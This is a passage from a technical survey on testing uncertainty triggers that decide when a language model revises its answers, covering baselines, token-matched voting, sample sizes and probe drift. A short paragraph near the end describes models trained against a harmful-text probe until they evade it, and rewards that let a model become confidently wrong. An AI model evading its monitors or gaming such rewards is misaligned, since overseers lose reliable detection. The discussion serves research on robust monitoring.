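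*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score very well on a check requiring few resources, rejects those that score very badly, and uses a more resource-intensive check only for those in between. Accepting answers without the second check depends on the best-scoring answers being mostly right. For CodeLlama 7B on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stronger tests, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the 10% of programs in which the model was most confident had a 66% pass rate, compared with 46% for all programs. On BigCodeBench, none of the programs in the most confident 10% passed for either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, so a system that accepted those programs without testing would have accepted only incorrect ones.

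That result may partly reflect a faulty set-up. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed only 8.2% of the BigCodeBench tasks, while Rakasi and colleagues measured 29.7% for the smaller 3B version on a subset. If many of the 7B model's outputs were cut short or malformed, they could be both confident and wrong for reasons that have little to do with programming. The same problem can occur in a deployed system, and a gate that never checks confident answers will miss it. Sending a small random sample of those answers to the outside check would reveal the problem.

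## Testing whether a trigger earns its place

A test of a trigger has to measure the final answers, because a signal can rank answers almost perfectly and still be useless as a trigger. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) had a small model play a text-based household game and measured how often each move stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. If a move seldom stayed the same, the system replaced it. The agreement score separated successful games from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the system succeeded at the same 11 of 30 tasks as the model alone and needed 4.6 times as many calls.

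### One run, six comparisons

A developer can get most of the evidence from one run over a set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question and then revises its answer, whether or not the trigger would fire. The developer records both answers, whether each is right, whether the marking program could read it, the uncertainty score and the number of tokens. A trigger that acts after an answer is finished only chooses between the original and the revision, so the developer can calculate its accuracy at any threshold from these records. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses this method, choosing the threshold on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. Triggers that interrupt an answer need a new run for each threshold.

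| Compare the gate with | What a win rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Never revising | The revisions it allows do as much harm as good |
| 2. Always revising | The gain comes from revision, and the gate adds nothing |
| 3. Revising a random share at the same rate | The gain depends only on how many answers it revises |
| 4. A majority vote at equal computation | Extra samples would have been a better use of the tokens |
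| 5. A predictor that sees only the question | The signal only recognises hard questions |
| 6. The model's stated confidence | Asking the model would have worked as well |

As Zhang explains, the first two comparisons require only counts of the repairs and harms that the gate allows and blocks. A gate that performs slightly worse than always revising may still be worth using, but only because it saves computation.

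### The random gate, worked on published figures

If revising every answer changes accuracy by G, revising a random share q of them changes it by q × G on average, because revision fixes and breaks answers at the same rates in a random share as in the full set.

In Sun's experiment with DeepSeek-v3.2 on MMLU-Pro, re-asking every question gained 23.63 points, while the entropy gate re-asked 61.06% of the questions and gained 23.31. A random gate re-asking the same share would gain about 14.4 points (0.6106 × 23.63), so about 8.9 points of the entropy gate's gain came from which questions it selected. With 12,032 questions, the gains from random gates would typically differ by only about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

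Sun's results by subject also allow a rough question-only comparison. Suppose a gate ignores entropy and re-asks every question in the eight subjects that gained most, then adds physics questions until it reaches the same 61%. Re-asking the questions whose answers Sun's gate had kept gained only 38 more across all subjects, so the estimate below counts this gain as zero.

| Questions re-asked | Share | Gain in points |
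|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 61% | 14.4 |
| Chosen by subject | 61% | 21.3 |
| Chosen by entropy | 61% | 23.3 |
| All | 100% | 23.6 |

Only about 2 of the 8.9 points required any information beyond the name of the subject. The subject rule benefits from hindsight, since the subjects were chosen using the test results. But each subject has hundreds of questions, so choosing subjects on a development set would probably have produced much the same list.

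### The accuracy–revision-rate curve

Testing a single threshold gives the answer accuracy at only one revision rate. To measure the others, the developer sorts the answers from most to least uncertain, revises the first 1%, then the first 2%, and so on, and plots accuracy against the share revised. The curve starts at the accuracy of never revising and ends at the accuracy of always revising. A straight line between these ends represents a gate that picks answers to revise at random, and the curve's height above the line measures how much accuracy the trigger gains by selecting which answers to revise.

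When accuracy is plotted against the share of answers revised, a curve that peaks above both ends shows that the gate can raise accuracy, while one that climbs early and then levels off shows that it can save computation. Sun's threshold sweep follows the second pattern. Accuracy is 60.7% with no revision, 83.7% with 53% of answers revised, about 84.2% with 76% revised, and 84.35% with all revised. Revising a random 53% would give an expected accuracy of only 73.2%.

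Plotting the shares of repairs and harms that a gate allows at each revision rate shows differences that accuracy doesn't. One gate might allow 100 repairs and 60 harms, and another 50 repairs and 10 harms. Both add 40 correct answers overall, but if each harm counts as much as two repairs, the first gate scores −20 and the second 30.

Tied scores can distort any of these curves. In one of Sethi's tests on GSM8K, keeping the 30 of 50 answers with the most agreement gave 100% accuracy, but eight answers were tied at the cutoff, so which of them were kept depended on their order in the file. Breaking the ties at random gives 99.2% on average, and the least favourable order gives 96.7%.

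### Voting with the same number of tokens

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to compare methods fairly with voting. The model writes 16 independent answers to each question. The paper repeatedly draws smaller groups from these answers to measure the accuracy and token use of a vote of any size up to 16. It compares each method with a vote that uses the same number of generated tokens, including those in critiques and discarded drafts.

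The experiment covered seven methods on two sets of 150 mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons with voting, no method was reliably better, and in ten the method was reliably worse. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per question, and 73.0% with voting at the same token count. These results don't rule out a useful trigger, because Self-Refine revises every answer and a trigger would use fewer tokens by revising only some. But the trigger would still have to score higher than voting with the same number of tokens.

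The Reflexion method retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer right, so the method never retried and amounted to a single attempt. Its accuracy still looked respectable for the compute it used, so a paper should report the revision rate next to the accuracy.

A vote can also be too large for a fair comparison. *CoRefine* (2026) uses confidence to guide revision and scored 90.0% on AIME 2024 with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, against 90.6% for a vote among 20 answers. It used 79.5% fewer tokens than the vote. With the same number of tokens as CoRefine, a vote could include about four answers, and it might score nearly as well as the vote among 20.

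### Question difficulty and stated confidence

One test of a trigger is whether a predictor that never sees the answer does as well. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) used probes to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B would pass their tests. A probe with access to the finished program had an AUROC of 0.886, and a probe at the end of the problem, before any code existed, had 0.891. When comparing programs for the same problem, the two probes scored 0.553 and 0.514, both close to guessing.

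OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave a different result. The probe given the program scored 0.851, and the probe given only the problem scored 0.720. When tested on programs for the same problem, the probe given the program still scored 0.772. The comparison with a problem-only probe therefore has to be repeated for each model.

Stated confidence is a weak baseline if the system uses only the word the model writes. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B labelled 97.5% of its answers to mathematics problems as confident, so a trigger that selected only the rest would revise 2.5% of answers. The probability the model assigns to the word gives a finer-grained score, with an AUROC of 0.665, and is a fairer baseline where the interface provides it.

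### How many questions the test needs

Because the gate and the baseline answer the same questions, only questions on which they differ matter. If the gate allows R repairs and H harms among N questions, an approximate 95% interval for its gain over never revising is

(R − H ± 1.96 × √(R + H)) / N

Zhang's gate for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ allowed revisions that corrected 276 wrong answers and broke 106 right ones. The net gain was 170 ± 38 correct answers, or 4.0 to 6.4 percentage points. This range doesn't account for the upward bias from choosing a threshold on the same questions used to measure the gain.

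For other comparisons, a paired bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two policies. The analyst draws N questions at random with replacement, computes the difference on that draw, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the test has several answers per problem, the analyst should draw whole problems, as Campos and colleagues do, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

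The number of questions can be worked out beforehand. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a gain δ at the 5% significance level:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the per-question difference between the two policies. If the gate allows repairs on a share b of all questions and harms on a share c, then δ = b − c and σ² = b + c − δ². For a one-point gain from 2% repairs and 1% harms, σ² is 0.03 − 0.0001 = 0.0299, and N is 7.85 × 0.0299 / 0.0001, or about 2,350.

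| Repairs allowed | Harms allowed | Questions needed to detect a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 780 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,350 |
| 5% | 4% | 7,050 |

GSM8K, with 1,319 test questions, is large enough only for the first row. Testing the two policies on separate sets of questions would take far more, about 29,000 per set to tell 75% from 76%. Kotawala found that even with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten fell short of this standard.

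A test can have too few mistakes to show whether a gate helps. Even if it causes no harms, a gate needs at least six repairs for a significant result, because six changes in the same direction have a 3.1% probability by chance and five have 6.3%. In one of Sethi's tests, the model initially got only 4 of 60 GSM8K questions wrong, so even a perfect gate would have reached a p-value of only 0.125. A larger test may not be enough, because models don't repair every mistake. By Yang and colleagues' figures, Qwen2.5 72B would get about 57 questions wrong on the full GSM8K test and repair about four of them, too few for any gate on that procedure to show a significant gain.

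### How results mislead

A threshold tuned on the test questions is usually reported as the best result of a sweep, with no second set of questions to confirm it. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues kept the test labels encrypted until they had fixed the threshold. Among 25 combinations of model and task, only Qwen3.5 9B on TriviaQA seemed to offer both a usable signal and something to gain from choosing which answers to revise. On the test questions, its trigger beat the better of two baselines, never revising and always revising, by 0.5 percentage points, or one question in 200. It was not significantly better than a random trigger.

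An initial score far below published results for the same model, or for an older one, suggests that the first attempt was weak. Sun's history questions and Zhang's GSM8K runs both show this pattern. Giving the first attempt the same token limit and as much room to reason as the second corrects the problem.

Unreadable answers cause a related problem, because most marking programs count them as wrong. If the second answer is readable, the model seems to have corrected itself. Chen and colleagues separate the effects with an exact sum:

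change in accuracy = content + recovered − lost

"Content" is repairs minus harms where the program could read both answers. "Recovered" is right answers that replaced unreadable ones, and "lost" is the reverse. All three are shares of the full test. Qwen3.5 9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU by revising every answer, but 19.8% of its initial answers were unreadable, and content accounted for only 0.8 points of the gain. When the researchers kept the model's reasoning and forced it to name an option letter each time, the gain was 5.3 points. Some of that gain may be real correction, or the forced choice may have given the model another chance to answer.

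Cut-off answers can also make revision look harmful. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU when it revised under prompts that often cut answers short, but gained 8.0 under repaired prompts. Chen and colleagues also reran the "If-or-Else" prompt on two Qwen3.5 models and did not reproduce its reported gain. Papers should report the share of unreadable answers before and after revision.

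The rule that decides when to stop revising can leak correct labels into an experiment. This happened in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, and probably in the test-running loop of Rakasi and colleagues. The typical sign is a high revision rate with no correct answers made wrong. Running a fixed number of rounds, or scoring the result on tests that the loop never used, removes the advantage from the leak.

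If a method's gain comes from using extra tokens, the gain shrinks when the baseline gets the same token limit. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) proposes redirecting a model's reasoning at a learned point. With double the token limit, a plain rewrite came within one point of this method on Qwen3-4B, but the method kept a clear lead on Qwen3-8B. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single model with ten times the usual output limit did about as well as a debate among several copies, or better, with less computation. Its prompt also told it to verify its work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the higher limit.

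Random variation can also look like a small gain. In Sethi's larger experiment, six controllers improved on the model's first answers by at most one question out of 60 on GSM8K. It was always the same question, and the hosted model's answer to it varied even across identical requests at temperature zero. Repeating the baseline would reveal this variation.

### New tasks and new model versions

A trigger that passes all these tests can still fail later if the questions or the model change. Campos and colleagues trained probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. The problems came from the same pool, but no problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests. "Confidence" is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the program is correct.

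| Model and signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Confidence, which needs no training data, hardly changed, while gpt-oss's probe lost its whole lead. Changing the benchmark can hurt a probe more. The AUROC of a probe that predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's own verdict on a program was right fell from 0.70 on competition problems to 0.48 on practical tasks that use software libraries. Restricting the probe to six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict raised its AUROC on new languages from 0.67 to 0.73 but didn't help on the new benchmark.

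Some changes do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies models that mix up details within a prompt. A probe fitted once and then frozen still outperformed the models' own confidence by an average of 0.10 when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of distracting material changed. These are all variations on one task, which probably explains much of why they did less damage than a change of benchmark.

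A threshold can fail even if the score still ranks answers well. In one of Campos and colleagues' test sets, 42% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed their tests, compared with 24% of its C++ programs. A score that indicates a program is probably right in Python may therefore not do so in C++. The model version also matters. Sun's thresholds flagged 61% of the answers from DeepSeek-v3.2 but 21% of those from its reasoning version.

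Fine-tuning a model changes its hidden states, and therefore a probe's scores. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this change as the distance between the average hidden states before and after training, and proposes a method that usually keeps it smaller than standard fine-tuning does. Suppose an update lowers every raw probe score by 0.8. An answer's score might fall from 2.2 (a probability of 0.90) to 1.4 (0.80). With a break-even value of 0.87, the system would start revising that answer. The AUROC would not change. Refitting the probe's constant on some newly marked answers would correct the shift. If the update also changes which direction separates right from wrong answers, the probe needs new weights.

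### When training or revision changes the signal

Training can make a signal better or worse, depending on what it rewards. Jenane and colleagues improved a model's stated confidence by rewarding accurate estimates, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in models trained on human preferences. Rewarding a low uncertainty score is riskier, because a model can earn the reward by becoming either right or confidently wrong. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) tested this kind of pressure on probes for harmful text. Training a model against a fixed probe lowered the probe's scores, but a refitted probe recovered with only about 5% of its training examples coming from the altered model. It is uncertain whether correctness probes would recover as easily, or how quickly entropy would become less useful under the same pressure.

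Interventions at run time can also make a probe's score unreliable if they change the layers it depends on. Li and colleagues adjust a model's computation when a probe detects unwarranted confidence, and to avoid this problem they change only the layers after the one the probe reads. A system that steers hidden states to encourage criticism should do the same.

In Sun's experiment, revision also shrank the gap in average entropy between right and wrong answers by more than half. Before re-asking, the averages were 0.84 nats for right answers and 1.57 for wrong ones. Among the final answers, they were 0.94 and 1.26. Re-asking had fixed many of the uncertain mistakes, and the model was more confident, on average, in the wrong answers that remained. A second round of revision would therefore need its own threshold.

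An operator can watch for some of these changes without marking any answers by tracking the revision rate and the spread of scores. A sudden shift in either is a reason to retest. But the gate can stop working while the revision rate stays steady, so the operator should also mark a random sample of the answers the gate leaves unrevised. If 89% of them are right, as in Sun's experiment, a sample of 200 answers gives an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points. To check whether revision is still worthwhile, the operator needs a second sample in which the model revises every answer, regardless of its score.
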